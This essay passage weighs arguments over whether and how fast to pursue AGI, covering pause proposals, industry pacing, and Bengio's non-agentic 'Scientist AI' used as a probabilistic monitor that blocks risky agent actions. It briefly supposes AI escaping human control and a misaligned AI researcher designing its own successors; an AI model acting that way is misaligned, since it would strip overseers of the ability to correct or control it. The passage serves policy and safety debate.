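The attention claim depends mainly on AGI being far off. If AGI is near, talk of it might still take up time that legislators would otherwise spend on biased software, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't rule this out. But to call that talk a distraction, critics would have to show that AGI matters less than biased software for some other reason.

They could say it is unlikely to be harmful, that nobody can do anything about it, or that present harms are certain while future ones are not. These positions are reasonable, but each needs an argument that Grosz didn't give.

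A late arrival date for AGI wouldn't fully restore the premise either, because preparation takes time. Suppose it takes 13 years to learn how to control AGI. Work that started in 2018 would finish in 2031. If it starts in 2026 instead, it would finish in 2039, and on the panel's figures there is about a 20% chance that AGI arrives before that.

The resource claim doesn't depend on how soon AGI arrives. Whether AGI spending sets back near-term work depends on where the money and people would otherwise have gone and on how much near-term work benefits from AGI research. That benefit may be growing if models that can prove famous conjectures also help with ordinary research, but this depends on what the models can do today.

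The direction claim doesn't depend on AGI being far off either. If replacing physicians and teachers is a mistake, it is a mistake in 2028 as well as in 2099. A near date makes the choice more urgent, because hospitals and schools rebuilt around machines that work alone will find it hard to change back. It also makes the claim harder to defend on performance grounds, since adding a person will help on fewer tasks.

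The disagreement about definitions matters more as the forecast dates get closer. AGI is forecast for 2028 under one definition and for the 2050s under another. Bengio expects systems to be dangerous in some ways while still stupid in others, so he thinks a single date is the wrong thing to look for.

### Too near and too dangerous

A different argument against pursuing AGI has become prominent as the forecasts have changed. It goes roughly like this:

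1. AI that is far more capable than people may be only a few years away.
2. Nobody yet knows how to keep such AI under control.
3. Losing control of it could be catastrophic and impossible to undo.
4. Competing companies will not wait for a solution of their own accord.
5. Therefore, they should agree to slow down or stop, or governments should make them.

The premise about dates is the opposite of Grosz's. Its supporters don't think people spend too much time worrying about AGI.

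In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign, along with politicians and celebrities who disagree on most other issues. The statement doesn't mention AGI, and it acknowledges that AI tools may bring great benefits to health and prosperity. But if an AGI could quickly build its own successors, a ban on superintelligence would have to cover AGI too.

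Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a milder proposal in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He would keep the goal but reach it more slowly, so that safety measures could catch up. He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call.

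After METR's investigation, some people went further and called for a pause. Paul Christiano, who is on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, said it should last until researchers are much better at aligning AI with human intentions and at securing it. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to design its successors would leave people in a very bad position.

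Combined with Grosz's, this argument may give researchers a reason not to build AGI whether it is far off or near, because it distracts from present problems in the first case and is dangerous in the second. But Grosz mostly objected to thinking about AGI, and the combined argument doesn't support that objection, because anyone who takes seriously the possibility that AGI is near and dangerous has to spend a lot of time on frightening scenarios.

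The two arguments also stop applying under different conditions. Someone who wants a pause because AGI is dangerous should drop that objection once researchers can make it safe. Grosz's objection would remain, because a perfectly obedient AGI could still replace a teacher.

Still, Grosz and the advocates of a pause agree on a lot. They think people's decisions can change how the technology develops. They want developers to work out the consequences before releasing a system, and they would let most useful applications of AI continue. Grosz hoped that companies would compete on how well their systems work with people, as Volvo did on the safety of its cars. Amodei's evaluators might help, since customers can't reward a safer company unless someone independent can tell them which one it is.

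### Scientist AI

Bengio has proposed another aim for researchers who think AGI is near. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that the danger comes mainly from agency, meaning that a system has goals and acts on the world to achieve them. They would rather build a "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts but doesn't act.

It would have two parts. One would generate theories that could explain the data and estimate how probable each is. The other would use all of those theories to answer questions, giving its answers as probabilities.

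Such a system could check the actions of less trustworthy ones. Suppose an AI agent tries to change the settings on a hospital's network, and the hospital blocks any action with more than a 2% chance of serious harm. The Scientist AI has two theories of how the network works. The first is 90% likely to be right and implies a 1% chance of harm. The second is 10% likely and implies a 40% chance. The overall chance is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%, so the hospital blocks the action. If the system had used only the more likely theory, it would have reported a 1% chance, and the hospital would have allowed the action.

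Bengio rejects autonomy rather than generality, which is what critics of one-size-fits-all systems reject. His Scientist AI could know as much as any AGI, but it fits awkwardly with Grosz's alternative. On her theory, a teammate has intentions, is committed to the shared goal and helps without being asked. A Scientist AI would have no intentions. A doctor could ask it whether a new medicine might explain a child's cough, but it would not alert her on its own initiative when the prescription changed.

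People could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out its answers. Customers are also paying for agents because agents get work done, so a company that sold only answers might lose to its competitors. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea away from commercial pressure. Nobody has yet shown that a Scientist AI would be as capable as the agents it is supposed to check, and it won't be much use if it understands less than they do.

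### The case against slowing down

Jensen Huang and President Trump rejected Amodei's call. Huang would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, but others have better reasons for opposing one.

If AI can speed up medical research, some people will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived. Grosz made a version of this point to Ford when she opposed halting AI research. The reply is that a pause would only postpone the benefits, whereas extinction would eliminate them. The strength of this reply depends on how likely extinction is and how much a pause would reduce that likelihood, neither of which is known even roughly. Hospitals could also keep using existing models during a pause on developing more capable ones.

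A second objection is that rivals won't stop. Grosz herself thought that halting AI research would let China get ahead. But Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself, so an American company that races ahead may only be developing it for both countries. That is a good reason to improve security first, but it doesn't show that China would agree to a pause or that anyone could verify that it kept to one.

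The evidence for acting quickly is also weak in places. If OpenAI's more modest finding is closer to the truth than METR's, an emergency pause would give up real benefits to prevent an explosion that wasn't coming. Advocates of a pause can answer that certainty may come too late to be useful. But they could give that answer in any year, whatever the evidence, so they need to specify what result would persuade them that the danger had passed.

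Hassabis has argued that rules written before people understand the technology could do damage, and that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". But he has warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raise their standards, according to The Free Press Journal. He could consistently want higher standards now and detailed laws later if companies keep to the standards voluntarily.

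It is too early to know whether they will. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. Most of that year came before his essay, so the speedup doesn't show that he was insincere. A better test will be whether METR or another evaluator later finds that Anthropic's pace has fallen.
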